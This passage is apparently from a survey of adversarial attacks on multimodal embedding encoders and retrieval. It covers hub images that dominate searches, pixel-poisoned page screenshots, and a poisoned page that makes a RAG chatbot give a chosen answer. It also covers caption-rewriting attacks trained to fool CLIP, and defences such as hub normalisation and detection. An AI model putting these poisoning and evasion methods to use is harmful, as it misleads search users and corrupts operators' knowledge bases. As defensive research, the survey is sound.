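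The main test used a gallery of 5,000 COCO images, with their 25,000 captions as queries. Each hub began as a random image from the gallery, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a sample of 100 captions. With ImageBind as the encoder, one hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

Adding the hub image cut the share of captions for which ImageBind ranked the right image first from 48.4% to 10.9%. Recall@10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one added image can push a right answer down by only one place. For more than half of the captions where the hub ranked first, ImageBind would have ranked a wrong image first anyway.

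The similarity scores help explain why this is so easy. In ImageBind, an image and its own caption have an average similarity of 0.311. The hub averaged 0.392 with all the captions, so it typically matched a caption better than the right image did. It did so despite being about 30 degrees away from its target, $c$. That angle comes from the ratio of 0.392 to 0.454, the average similarity that an embedding pointing exactly along $c$ would have had.

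These numbers result from the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy. In ImageBind, two captions have an average similarity of 0.219, while an image and a random caption average 0.014. Ordinary images are far from all captions, including their own, so an image that moves towards the captions can easily outrank them.

The advantage mostly disappears when the query is also an image. On a gallery of 200 bird photographs, an ImageBind hub ranked first for only 5.5% of image queries, although it reached the top ten for 87.7%. The study also used image queries to test a sample image-search application published by Pinecone, a vector database company. The application uses its own variant of CLIP, so the researchers built their hubs on a public CLIP model and added them to the bird gallery. The hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five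 for 31.7%. These results show that the attack can succeed against an encoder whose weights the attacker doesn't have, but a test with image queries and a small gallery can't confirm the 21,136 figure for captions.

The attacker also needs a fair idea of what people search for. Hubs built from the captions of a video dataset ranked first for 35.8% of COCO captions, while hubs built from text about bird species ranked first for only 4.8%. The perturbation budget matters less. A hub still ranked first for 62.8% of captions at 8/255, the smallest budget reported, though this budget is four times the 2/255 common in attacks on retrieval.

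### Which defences stop a hub

Natural hubs were a known nuisance, and search engineers already had corrections for them. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested querybank normalisation, in which the operator keeps a bank of typical queries and lists every item that ranks first for at least one of them. When a listed item tops a new search, the system replaces its score $s(q,j)$ with

$$\frac{e^{\beta s(q,j)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta s(b_k,j)}}$$

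where $b_1, \dots, b_K$ are the bank queries that match item $j$ best and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. An item that matches everything has a large denominator and drops down the ranking.

This cut the general-purpose hub's share of first-place results from 85.1% to zero, and Recall@1 for the right images recovered to 49.7%. The drawback is the computation, which the operator has to repeat whenever someone adds an item. A much faster version let the hub into the top ten for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% for the full version.

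Hubs aimed at a single topic evaded even the full version of the defence. To make one, the attacker averages only the queries about that topic. The researchers sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning and built hubs for individual clusters. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their cluster without the defence and for 95.3% with it. Hubs built for all captions containing a given word were weaker, but the defence only reduced their success rate from 28.6% to 22.9%. A bank of typical queries contains few on any one topic, so the defence barely lowers a topical hub's score.

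The 100% figure overstates the attack's success, because the researchers tested each hub on the same captions they had built it from. In a harder test, they took the average only from other datasets' captions. The cluster hubs then ranked first for 72% to 97% of the COCO captions in their cluster, depending on the dataset. A real attacker is also more likely to want topical hubs, because a seller of running shoes gains little from appearing in searches for sofas and would be easier to catch doing so.

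Two studies from 2026 disagree somewhat on whether operators can find planted hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports catching 90% of them while flagging only 0.2% of items for review. Li (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, planted vectors near the centre of the stored ones and found that detection worked against some routes of attack and failed against others. Corrections for hubness either reduced accuracy a lot or gave little protection. Detection seems more promising than correction, but a high catch rate on one set of hubs doesn't guarantee a similar rate on hubs built differently.

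### Poisoned page screenshots

Some document search systems now embed a picture of each page, which saves them from having to extract text and tables. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, attacked two of these retrievers, DSE and ColPali. DSE turns a page into one vector. ColPali produces many vectors for each page and one for each token of the query, and scores the pair with a rule known as MaxSim:

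$$S(q, d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j}\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

Each query vector $q_i$ finds its best match among the page vectors $d_j$, and the score adds up these best matches.

The researchers started from 100 Wikipedia screenshots that ranked near the bottom of a collection of 1.2 million. Unusually, they limited the share of pixels that each step could change, but not how far a pixel's value could move within the valid range. In another version, they shrank the page slightly and put all the noise in a margin around it, which left the content readable. The noise was often visible, so these results can't be compared directly with those at 8/255 or 16/255.

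When the attacker knew the queries, every poisoned page ranked first for all ten similar queries in its group, on both retrievers. In a follow-up with a single page, changing 0.5% to 1% of the pixels per step was enough to reach the top five every time, and attacking ColPali required altering fewer pixels than attacking DSE.

The attack was less effective on unseen queries. The researchers optimised pages against about 30,000 training queries, with no limit on the share of pixels they could change, and tested them on 3,610 others. One poisoned page reached the top ten for 41.9% of these queries on DSE and 26.4% on ColPali, and ranked first for 11.8% and 10.3%. The researchers also moved a poisoned page into ten unfamiliar document collections. On DSE, it reached the top five for 69% and 53% of queries in two of them, but for 7% or fewer in the other eight.

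Zhuang and colleagues attribute ColPali's better performance on unseen queries to its more complex matching. That matching could also explain why ColPali did worse on known queries. Under MaxSim, a page needs a good match for each query token. Ten questions about the same subject share most of their words, so a few altered regions might match them all, whereas thousands of unrelated questions would require far more.

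### Where the single-image attack weakened

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, tested that explanation more directly. They altered one page within a perturbation budget of 8/255, optimising it both to rank first and to make a chatbot give a chosen answer, and added it to the chatbot's knowledge base. They used three encoders: ColPali, a large version of CLIP, and GME, which, like DSE, gives each page a single vector. GME was fine-tuned from Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the family behind Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The table gives the share of target queries for which the altered page ranked first, with ranges across three chatbot models.

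| Encoder | One known query | Five similar known queries | All queries, tested on unseen ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large) | 100% | 80–88% | 90–98% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 12–20% | 0% |
| GME | 60–80% | 20–24% | 0% |

The single-query results come from five starting images, so each image accounts for 20 percentage points. On a second collection, made up of restaurant companies' sustainability reports, the attack on one known query succeeded every time on all three encoders. On the same collection, the attack on all queries reached 71% to 73% on CLIP, at most 5% on ColPali, and zero on GME.

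CLIP's poor performance at page retrieval explains part of the difference. Before the attack, it ranked a correct page first for only 21% of queries, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME, so the altered page faced weaker competition.

MaxSim accounts for some of ColPali's resistance. When the researchers replaced its maximum with an average, the altered page ranked first for 25% of queries instead of none. But GME doesn't use MaxSim, and the attack on all queries failed there too. Shereen and colleagues suggest that the modality gap explains the difference in vulnerability. In two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, CLIP's queries form a cluster well away from the pages, while the other two encoders' queries and pages are mixed together. If the queries are scattered among the pages, no single point lies near all of them. This explanation fits the hub results well, but a two-dimensional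 map of a high-dimensional space is fairly weak evidence.

The zeros also depend on how hard the attacker tried. This attack used 80 sample queries and 250 steps, and had to use the same noise to control the chatbot's answer. Zhuang and colleagues used 3,000 steps and hundreds of times as many queries, didn't limit the size of the changes, and got a page into ColPali's top ten for a quarter of unseen queries. Planting more images also helps the attacker. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports retrieval success close to 100% in a medical system at a poison rate of 0.08.

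In the single-image study, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw an image that would be retrieved for a given question, and it produced pictures with legible text. Against GME, these pictures ranked first every time, outperforming noise made with full access to the model's weights. They were less constrained than the noise because they didn't have to pass for an existing page, but the attacker needed only a written request to make them.

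### An early-fusion encoder

FuseLIP processes image and text together from the start and outputs a single vector for the pair. It first converts the image into a sequence of tokens by rounding each part of the image's representation to the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes. This rounding might help against attacks, since a small change to the pixels has no effect if the nearest codes stay the same.

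The rounding step gave FuseLIP almost no protection. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked the model on two retrieval tests that require it to embed images and texts jointly. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they passed the gradient through that step unchanged. With noise of up to 2/255, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 7.4% on one test and from 69.2% to 5.4% on the other. At 4/255, it fell to 0.8% and 1.4%. These attacks only had to cause a wrong answer, which is easier than promoting a particular image, but they also used much smaller noise budgets than the hub study. Retraining the tokenizer on attacked images brought accuracy at 2/255 back to roughly 50%.

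### Compression, resizing and unknown encoders

Most of these experiments pass the altered image straight to the encoder, but real websites usually resize and compress uploads first, which can destroy faint noise. JPEG compression cut the success of the illusions on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues included an approximation of JPEG in the attack's calculations, 88% of the new illusions survived compression. A hub built to withstand compression, blurring, cropping-like shifts and similar changes still ranked first for 24.6% of COCO captions, which is much less than 85% but would be more than enough for a spammer.

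Noise sometimes survives without any such preparation. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) describes altered figures that raised the scores AI reviewers gave to scientific papers. Resizing and JPEG compression removed only about 27% of the increase. However, those reviewers were chatbot-style models, and Shereen and colleagues leave the effect of compression on their poisoned pages to future work.

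Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, used a stronger cleaning method. They redrew each image several times with a generative model and combined the results, which cut the success of illusions on ImageBind to near zero. JPEG looked almost as good until the attack took it into account, so the most important test of redrawing is against an attacker who knows about it.

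Not knowing the encoder is a bigger obstacle. None of the single-image attacks on document retrieval worked when the noise came from other encoders, even when the researchers optimised it on several at once. Hubs transferred well between CLIP models of similar design but hardly at all between dissimilar ones. Attacks designed to transfer are improving, but *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports a success rate of only 17.58% for keeping the right captions out of the top ten on Flickr30K, almost double the previous method's rate.

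## Experiments that change the meaning of captions

An attacker can change a caption just by typing, whereas adding noise to an image requires control of the image file and usually the weights of an encoder. Researchers have studied caption attacks by editing a true caption until it is false and checking whether an encoder scores the false version as a better match for the image. Early experiments edited captions by fixed rules. More recent ones use a language model to write the false captions, and the most successful method retrains that model on the captions that worked. Nearly all the results come from CLIP and other encoders released before 2025.

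### Swapping nouns, numbers and relations

In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) replaced one noun in COCO captions with a "foil", the name of a similar object, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". They replaced a noun only if at least two of the image's captions used it, and they never chose a foil that named an object COCO's annotators had marked as present in the picture. From the remaining candidates, they kept the captions that an existing captioning program scored as most plausible. This gave them 297,268 pairs of true and false captions.

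The models of the time had to classify one caption at a time as right or wrong. The most accurate one accepted 92% of the true captions but caught only 36% of the false ones. A captioning model caught 45%, but it also rejected most of the true captions. When three people judged each caption, the majority caught 95% of the false ones.

The two question-answering models in the study made more mistakes when the foil was close in meaning to the original word, or when either word was common in the captions. One detected every caption in which "glove" had replaced "racket", but fewer than 1% of those in which "giraffe" had replaced "zebra". Fixed rules can also make faulty replacements. All the human judges accepted a caption about "blue and banana" birds, because the rule had treated the colour orange as the fruit.

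A search system never has to decide whether a caption is true, only which caption scores higher. Shi, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Visually-Grounded Semantics from Contrastive Adversarial Samples*, therefore added false captions to a real ranking. Their main target was VSE++, a dual encoder from 2017, and they made three kinds of change:

| Change | Effect on a caption in which someone feeds a banana to a cat |
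|---|---|
| Noun | The cat becomes a dog |
| Numeral | One cat becomes five |
| Relation | The cat feeds the person |

They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to exclude replacement nouns that were more general or more specific than the original, since replacing "cat" with "animal" would leave the caption true. But their rules compared the words only with each other, not with the image, so a caption with "dog" in place of "cat" would count as false even if the photograph also showed a dog.

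The test used 1,000 images and their 5,000 captions. For each image, the researchers added 300 altered versions of its own captions to the gallery. This reduced the share of images for which VSE++ ranked a correct caption first (Recall@1) from 55.7% to 35.6%. When the added captions contained only one kind of change, Recall@1 was 45.7% for nouns, 45.9% for numerals and 42.3% for relations. Shi and colleagues describe noun changes as the least harmful. This is true for Recall@10, which was 89.1% for nouns, 82.3% for numerals and 80.0% for relations, but Recall@1 was almost the same for nouns and numerals.

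In *UniVSE*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2019) adapted this attack to test a new encoder, Unified VSE. They made five false versions of every caption by replacing or adding an object, an attribute or a relation, and put all 25,000 into the gallery. The table shows Recall@1 for each kind of change. VSE-C is a version of VSE++ that Shi and colleagues had retrained on altered captions.

| Encoder | Original gallery | Objects changed | Attributes changed | Relations changed |
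|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE++ | 57.7% | 32.3% | 19.8% | 26.1% |
| VSE-C | 48.0% | 41.1% | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| Unified VSE | 64.3% | 45.3% | 35.3% | 39.0% |

Attribute changes harmed the performance of all three encoders more than the other caption changes did. This may be partly because adding an adjective, such as "brown" before "dog", can leave a caption true.

### How RoCOCO chooses a word to replace

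These attacks picked words more or less at random. Park and colleagues looked for words that an encoder barely registers. Their benchmark, RoCOCO, builds each false caption in four steps:

1. Delete each noun from the caption in turn, and measure how far the caption's embedding moves.
2. Do this with four text encoders, those of CLIP, BLIP and two older models called VSRN and VSE∞. Choose the noun that most of them rate as least influential.
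3. Replace that noun with another word.
4. Add the new caption to the gallery.

The measure in the first step is the embedding-influence score. For a caption $t$, a noun $w$ and a text encoder $g$, it is

$$EI(w) = 1 - \cos\big(g(t),\, g(t \setminus w)\big)$$

where $t \setminus w$ is the caption without the noun. Suppose that deleting "umbrella" from "A woman holding a red umbrella standing next to a tram" leaves an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, while deleting "tram" leaves one with a similarity of 0.90. The scores are then 0.02 and 0.10, so "umbrella" is the word to replace. The numbers are invented, but in the study "umbrella" did have less influence than "tram", and BLIP preferred a caption in which the woman holds a red gun.

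In over 70% of captions, the same noun was the least influential for at least two of the four encoders, although the encoders differed in design and training data.

Park and colleagues made four sets of false captions, each with its own rule for choosing the new word:

| Set | Where the new word comes from | Possible replacement for "umbrella" |
|---|---|---|
| Same-concept | The same group of concepts, such as tools | rope |
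| Diff-concept | A different group | pizza |
| Rand-voca | The vocabulary of BERT, a language model | almost any English word |
| Danger | Words about public security | gun |

Park and colleagues took 24 of their 31 concept groups from an earlier benchmark and added seven, including colours, materials and numbers. Each set has one false caption for each of COCO's 25,000 true test captions, which doubles the gallery to 50,000.

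### Results for 14 models

All 14 models lost accuracy on all four sets, with drop rates between 8% and 51%. The table gives Recall@1 for seven of them. "Fine-tuned" means the model had further training on COCO.

| Model | Original gallery | Same-concept | Diff-concept | Rand-voca | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.04% | 43.08% | 43.38% | 41.42% | 46.48% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 77.58% | 60.92% | 60.44% | 59.38% | 63.37% |
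| BLIP ViT-B | 70.54% | 48.52% | 43.30% | 34.84% | 42.39% |
| BLIP ViT-B, fine-tuned | 81.90% | 59.30% | 57.28% | 48.44% | 67.81% |
| BLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned | 82.36% | 70.46% | 70.32% | 64.56% | 72.37% |
| VSE∞, strongest version | 66.06% | 50.00% | 45.08% | 37.56% | 45.39% |
| VSRN | 52.66% | 47.38% | 48.36% | 44.98% | 46.78% |

A high score on the original gallery was a poor predictor of how well a model would handle the false captions. The two fine-tuned BLIP models started within half a point of each other, but the smaller one finished 16 points behind on random words. VSRN, from 2019, started 13 points behind VSE∞ and finished seven points ahead. The four models used to choose the nouns did no worse than the other ten, so the false captions weren't meaningfully tailored to those four.

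RoCOCO adds one false caption for every true one, so an encoder that ignored the changed word completely would in effect choose between the two at random and lose about half of its correct answers. BLIP ViT-B without fine-tuning lost 51% on random words, which is no better than chance. CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 26%, roughly halfway between ignoring the word and always rejecting the false caption.

The same reasoning makes the older attacks easier to compare with RoCOCO. An encoder that scored edited captions the same as the originals would keep fewer correct answers as a study added more false captions.

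| Test | False captions per true one | Share of Recall@1 kept if the encoder ignored the edits | Share actually kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, all changes | 60 | about 2% | 64% (VSE++) |
| Wu and colleagues, attributes | 5 | about 17% | 34% (VSE++) |
| Park and colleagues, random words | 1 | about 50% | 49% (BLIP ViT-B), 74% (CLIP ViT-L/14) |

Seen this way, VSE++ did surprisingly well against the 2018 attack. It lost more than a third of its correct answers, but it faced 60 false captions for every true one. The comparison is rough because many of the 2018 captions were clumsy ("feeding a cat in a banana") and may have been easy to reject.

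Park and colleagues also tested captions with the least influential noun deleted and not replaced. A shortened caption is awkward but usually not false, so an accurate model should penalise it less than a caption with a wrong noun. CLIP ViT-L/14 did the opposite. Its Recall@1 fell to 39.22% with shortened captions, lower than with any of the four sets of false captions. The fine-tuned BLIP ViT-B scored 59.28%, almost identical to its 59.30% on the same-concept set. Both models scored captions with a wrong noun much like captions with a missing one. Deleting the most influential noun lowered Recall@1 far less, to 48.58% for CLIP and 72.74% for BLIP, so the influence score does identify words that carry little weight in a model's output.

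### Is it the meaning or just a strange word?

Random words reduced most models' performance the most, but they also produced the oddest captions. One begins "A war on bicycle", where the original had "man". Park and colleagues list such unnatural sentences as a limitation. An encoder might fail on this caption because "war" almost never appears in such a position in its training data, in which case the failure would be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary false captions.

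The diff-concept set allows a partial check. Its replacements are as unrelated to the original word as the random ones, but they are common in captions. If the random words caused errors because they were unusual, the diff-concept captions should cause far fewer errors.

| Model | Drop rate, diff-concept | Drop rate, random words |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 23% | 23% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 23% | 26% |
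| BLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned | 15% | 22% |
| BLIP ViT-B, fine-tuned | 30% | 41% |
| VSE∞, strongest version | 32% | 43% |

Unfamiliar words made little difference for CLIP, but they added about 11 points to the loss for the smaller BLIP and VSE∞, roughly a quarter of the total. BLIP's fall from 81.90% to 48.44% therefore overstates its trouble with meaning, though most of the loss remains when the words are familiar. On the same-concept set, the mildest of the three for this model, BLIP still lost 28% of its correct answers.

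BLIP ViT-B's performance dropped slightly less with same-concept words than with unrelated ones, and VSE∞'s dropped considerably less. This is surprising because "rope" is closer to "umbrella" than "pizza" is, and the models in the FOIL study made more mistakes with similar words. The reason may be that RoCOCO only replaces nouns that already had little effect on the encoder's output, so the choice of replacement doesn't matter much.

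The same-concept set has its own flaw because nobody checked the new captions against the pictures. In one example, "Christmas" replaces "Thanksgiving" in the description of a table set for a traditional dinner, but a photograph may not show which holiday it is.

Replacing one well-chosen word does more damage than replacing several at random. When Park and colleagues replaced two randomly chosen words per caption with random vocabulary, the fine-tuned BLIP ViT-B still scored 73.62%, compared with 48.44% after a single well-chosen replacement. With five words replaced at random, it scored 80.48%, close to its original score. VSE∞ did worse, ranking an altered caption first for 27.5% of images even with five random words in the caption. The altered captions that ranked first usually kept at least one correct keyword, such as "motorcycle", which suggests that a few words accounted for most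 of the match.

### The altered images in RoCOCO

The other half of the benchmark alters the images and uses captions as the queries. Park and colleagues either blended each picture with an unrelated one or pasted a patch of the unrelated picture over it. A blend is

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x'$$

where $x$ is the original, $x'$ the unrelated image and $\lambda$ the share of the original that remains. They added 5,000 altered images to the 5,000 originals.

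With $\lambda = 0.9$, Recall@1 fell from 36.14% to 25.49% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 65.06% to 41.87% for the fine-tuned BLIP ViT-L. With $\lambda = 0.6$, where the blending is much more obvious, CLIP recovered to 32.01%. Ranking a blended photograph above the clean version is a less serious error than the caption errors, because a photograph with a 10% trace of another picture still shows what its caption describes. The patches are a better test when they cover something that the caption mentions. In one case, BLIP chose a picture with a patch over one boy's face for a query about two children.

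### A writer that learns from its successes

A fixed rule makes only one false caption, but an attacker could write several, see which one scores highest, and learn from the result. The benchmark MAC, by Ahn and colleagues, does this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024.

The model is instructed to write a caption that contradicts the original but that the encoder would score as a better match for the picture. It should change only a few words and avoid easy negations such as "not" and "without". The model receives only the true caption, not the picture, and writes four candidates. Under MAC, an attack succeeds if the candidate scores higher than the true caption, is not entailed by it, has similar wording, and follows the rules. The program picks at random among the candidates that meet all four conditions, or picks any candidate if none do.

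Without any training, this attack succeeded against CLIP for 19.19% of COCO captions. The model was ViT-H/14, a large open version of CLIP, rather than one of the OpenAI models in RoCOCO.

Ahn and colleagues then retrained the writer on its own successes. They had it write 64 candidates for each caption in the training set, kept captions that met all four conditions, and fine-tuned the model to make such captions more likely. If $\tilde{t}_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the successful caption $\tilde{t}_i$ and $t_i$ is the original, the training minimises

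$$-\sum_i \sum_j \log P(\tilde{t}_{i,j} \mid \tilde{t}_{i,1}, \dots, \tilde{t}_{i,j-1},\, t_i)$$

This is the ordinary way to train a language model on examples. Success against CLIP rose to 42.03%, still with four attempts per caption.

A writer trained like this tends to repeat itself. Ahn and colleagues measured variety by listing every word-level edit, such as "insert the noun *man*", and computing the entropy

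$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of all edits that are of type $j$. $H$ is zero if the writer always makes the same edit, and it grows as the edits become more varied. Retraining lowered it from 7.57 to 7.45. To correct this, the researchers went through the training captions again, and wherever a caption had several successful rewrites they kept the one that raised $H$ most for the whole set. This brought $H$ up to 7.75, with success unchanged at 42.10%. RoCOCO's danger set scores only 4.45, because the insertion of "weapon" alone makes up more than a quarter of its edits.

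The method also worked on video and sound. LanguageBind encodes several media into one space, and CLAP encodes sound and text. The table shows the success rates with four attempts.

| Medium | Encoder | Dataset | Untrained writer | Retrained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CLIP | COCO | 19.19% | 42.10% |
| Images | CLIP | Flickr30K | 17.42% | 34.42% |
| Video | LanguageBind | MSRVTT | 24.80% | 45.60% |
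| Video | LanguageBind | LSMDC | 37.30% | 54.80% |
| Sound | LanguageBind | AudioCaps | 29.02% | 52.87% |
| Sound | CLAP | AudioCaps | 24.07% | 33.11% |

When Ahn and colleagues trained a writer against each of several other image encoders, the success rate on COCO was 41.04% for SigLIP, 40.81% for NegCLIP and 32.50% for BLIP. It was 36.38% for LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot-style model that had to answer whether the caption matched the picture. NegCLIP's developers had trained it on hard negatives, including captions with their words swapped around, but this gave no visible protection against a writer that could adapt. However, NegCLIP is based on a much smaller CLIP than the one in the main test, so the similar success rates don't prove that the training was useless.

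With a single attempt against video captions, GPT-4o met all the conditions 14.4% of the time, compared with 7.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached 24.8%, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that several tries with a small model beat one try with a large one. A fair comparison would also give GPT-4o four attempts, but they didn't report that result.

The attack also worked on longer picture descriptions, which averaged 60 words. With 16 attempts, its success rate rose from 14.34% to 48.45% after retraining. One altered description gave a car a cracked windshield, changed "many cars" to "few cars" and made a building dilapidated. However, the limit on rewording is half the average caption length, which allows changes to about 30 words in these descriptions.

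MAC compares each false caption with one true caption, so none of these percentages measures a fall in recall. In a search of COCO, an image has five true captions, and a false one has to score higher than all five to rank first.

### What the strict conditions remove

Ahn and colleagues also ran RoCOCO's captions through their own test, which shows how many of the apparent successes still count as successes under that test. All rows below are for the same version of CLIP.

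| False captions | Attempts | Score above the true caption | Meet all four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCOCO, same-concept | 1 | 17.09% | 5.29% |
| RoCOCO, diff-concept | 1 | 17.92% | 2.75% |
| RoCOCO, random words | 1 | 24.33% | 1.99% |
| RoCOCO, danger | 1 | 20.24% | 7.88% |
| Untrained language model | 1 | 28.52% | 6.88% |
| Untrained language model | 4 | 37.29% | 19.19% |
| Retrained language model | 4 | 47.93% | 42.10% |

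The conditions nearly reverse the ranking of the RoCOCO sets. Random words appear to be the strongest attack by score alone, but they are the weakest once the other conditions apply. Fewer than a third of the successful same-concept captions also meet those conditions.

The limit on rewording can't explain many of these failures, since a RoCOCO caption differs from the original by one word. Most of them probably come from the entailment check. In some cases the new word may have left the caption true. In others the entailment models may have failed to detect a nonsensical word, as CLIP did. These last cases are encoder errors that MAC doesn't count, so 1.99% could be too low for the random words, while 24.33% is almost certainly too high.

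With one attempt each, the untrained language model did no better than the danger set's fixed rule, at 6.88% against 7.88%. Its advantage came from repeated attempts and retraining. Retraining mostly made the model better at following the rules. The share of captions that outscored the true one rose by about 11 points, from 37.29% to 47.93%, while full success, which also requires the caption to be valid, rose by 23 points. About half of the captions that fooled CLIP were valid before retraining, and 88% were valid afterwards. Ahn and colleagues break down the video results by condition, and these show the same pattern. The pass rate rose by 11 points for the encoder's score, 20 for the entailment check and 15 for the limit on rewording.

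The quality of the entailment check therefore matters a lot, because a writer trained against a faulty judge will learn to exploit its faults. GPT-4 agreed with the automatic verdicts on over 93% of 1,000 captions. A small human check on video captions gave an F1 score above 0.9, but this is less impressive if most of the new captions contradicted the old ones. If five out of six did, a judge that called every pair a contradiction would score 0.91. A larger check on the COCO captions, with people looking at the photographs, would show how much of the 42.10% is real.

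### Encoders from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of RoCOCO or MAC on an encoder from 2025 or 2026. The closest work tests newer encoders on other sets of altered captions. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests several encoders, including SigLIP 2, Meta's Perception Encoder and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, by having them rank candidate captions for an image. *CORE* (2026) tests both sizes of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, and the similar VLM2Vec-V2, on captions with negations and captions with replaced or swapped objects and attributes.

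Those benchmarks use captions written in advance, so they can test whether a newer encoder detects a typical false caption, but not how well it would resist an attacker who keeps trying. MAC's results suggest the difference is large, since four attempts and some retraining raised the attack success rate against the same CLIP from about 7% to 42%.

Developers have also started using language models to write false captions for training. In *RePair* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash edits the wrong captions that a retriever ranked highest, and the edited captions serve as hard negatives. The method resembles MAC's but has the opposite aim, and it could make future encoders harder to fool.

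Rerunning MAC would take little compute. The original experiments ran on a single graphics card, and the attack needs only embeddings, which anyone can compute for an encoder with public weights. Llama-3.1-8B is also weak at writing by late-2026 standards, so a current language model could probably exceed its 42% success rate against CLIP.

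## Tests with reworded, reordered and negated queries

Ordinary wording can fool an encoder, just as the caption attacks in the previous section can. Several research teams have measured how often this happens by rephrasing queries, shuffling their words or adding "no" and "not". They didn't search for the most damaging version, so their results show roughly what happens without an attacker. With CLIP, a harmless paraphrase can replace a third of the top hundred results, and the word "no" has very little effect. Newer encoders seem to handle paraphrases better, but at least one from 2025 still retrieves what the user asked to exclude.

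### Small edits to 190 video searches

Tran and Rossetto took 190 queries from TRECVID, a yearly evaluation of video search, and ran them on about a million video shots, each represented by one frame. They then edited the queries, searched again and compared the rankings.

The tests covered seven models. Five were versions of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, and one of these had a multilingual text encoder. FARE2-H14 was a CLIP model that Abad Rocamora and colleagues had retrained to withstand character edits. EVA02-L14 used the language model Llama-3-8B as its text encoder.

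| Type of edit | Examples | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Typos, capitals, an added full stop | Smallest |
| Syntactic | Keywords only, nouns and adjectives only, shuffled keywords | Considerably larger |
| Semantic | Synonyms, paraphrases | Very little overlap with the original results |

The baseline instability was 0.568, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with no results in common. This is the baseline term of a regression that also accounts for the model and the type of edit, not a simple average. The code can't use the misprinted formula, because that formula never gives a value below 0.95. But if the code stops at the hundredth result, even identical rankings would score 0.37, so 0.568 would indicate less instability than it seems to.

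Paraphrases changed the rankings so much mainly because they moved the query's embedding a long way. Across all the edits, the further the embedding moved, the more the ranking changed. Some of that movement may be correct, since few synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and Tran and Rossetto report no human check of the paraphrases.

Shuffling a query's words hurt retrieval less than cutting the query down to its nouns or keywords, so the models depended more on which words were present than on their order.

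Changes to punctuation and capitals caused the most brittleness, which is the change in the ranking relative to the movement of the embedding. A full stop hardly moves the embedding but still reorders the results. Most of the models ignore case and return identical rankings when only the capitals change, so the brittleness for capitals must come from the few that don't ignore it. These may include the multilingual model, which was unusually brittle even though its rankings were fairly stable.

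EVA02-L14 and FARE2-H14 had the lowest brittleness of the models tested. EVA02-L14 was the most robust to paraphrases but did badly on queries reduced to keywords, perhaps because its language model was trained mostly on full sentences.

The study measures how much the results change, but a change doesn't always make them worse, because a collection of a million frames contains many similar shots that can swap places. TRECVID also provides judgements of which shots are correct, so a follow-up could count how many correct shots each edit loses.

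### Paraphrases of captions and instructions

Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, proposed a simpler measure, the Paraphrase Ranking Stability Metric. Take $m$ versions of a query, which form $n = m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and let $T_a$ be the set of the first $k$ images for version $a$. The local form of the metric is the average share of images that two versions have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

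They tested CLIP, without specifying which version, on captions such as "A photo of a young female academic".

| Change to the caption | Shared among the first 100 | Shared among the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "An image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89% | 93% |
| "An image of" removed | 79% | 85% |
| One attribute replaced by a synonym | 70–74% | 77–81% |
| Both attributes replaced by synonyms | 63% | 73% |
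| Whole caption reworded by a language model | 64% | 73% |

Even changing "image" to "picture" in the query replaced 11 of the first 100 results. The dataset deliberately contains many pictures that differ only in a trait such as gender, so small changes in wording can easily affect which ones rank highest.

A second form of the metric compares the complete rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation never rose above 0.04. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that CLIP's overall rankings are extremely unstable, but this is hard to believe when two versions of a query share 89 of their first 100 images. The overlap figures are more plausible than the correlations. The program may have mistakenly correlated the lists of image numbers instead of each image's ranks in the two lists.

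In *PinPoint*, Mahadev, Yuan and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) tested a different kind of search, where the user supplies a picture and an instruction such as "make it more minimalist". They collected 7,635 of these queries, with six human-checked paraphrases each, and a gallery of 109,601 images. They measured accuracy by mean average precision over the first ten results (mAP@10), which is highest when correct images fill the top places. They measured sensitivity to wording as the gap between each query's best and worst paraphrase, averaged over all queries.

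| Method | mAP@10 | Gap between best and worst paraphrase | Gap divided by mAP@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta CLIP 2, picture only | 0.017 | 0.037 | 2.2 |
| Meta CLIP 2, picture and text | 0.044 | 0.114 | 2.6 |
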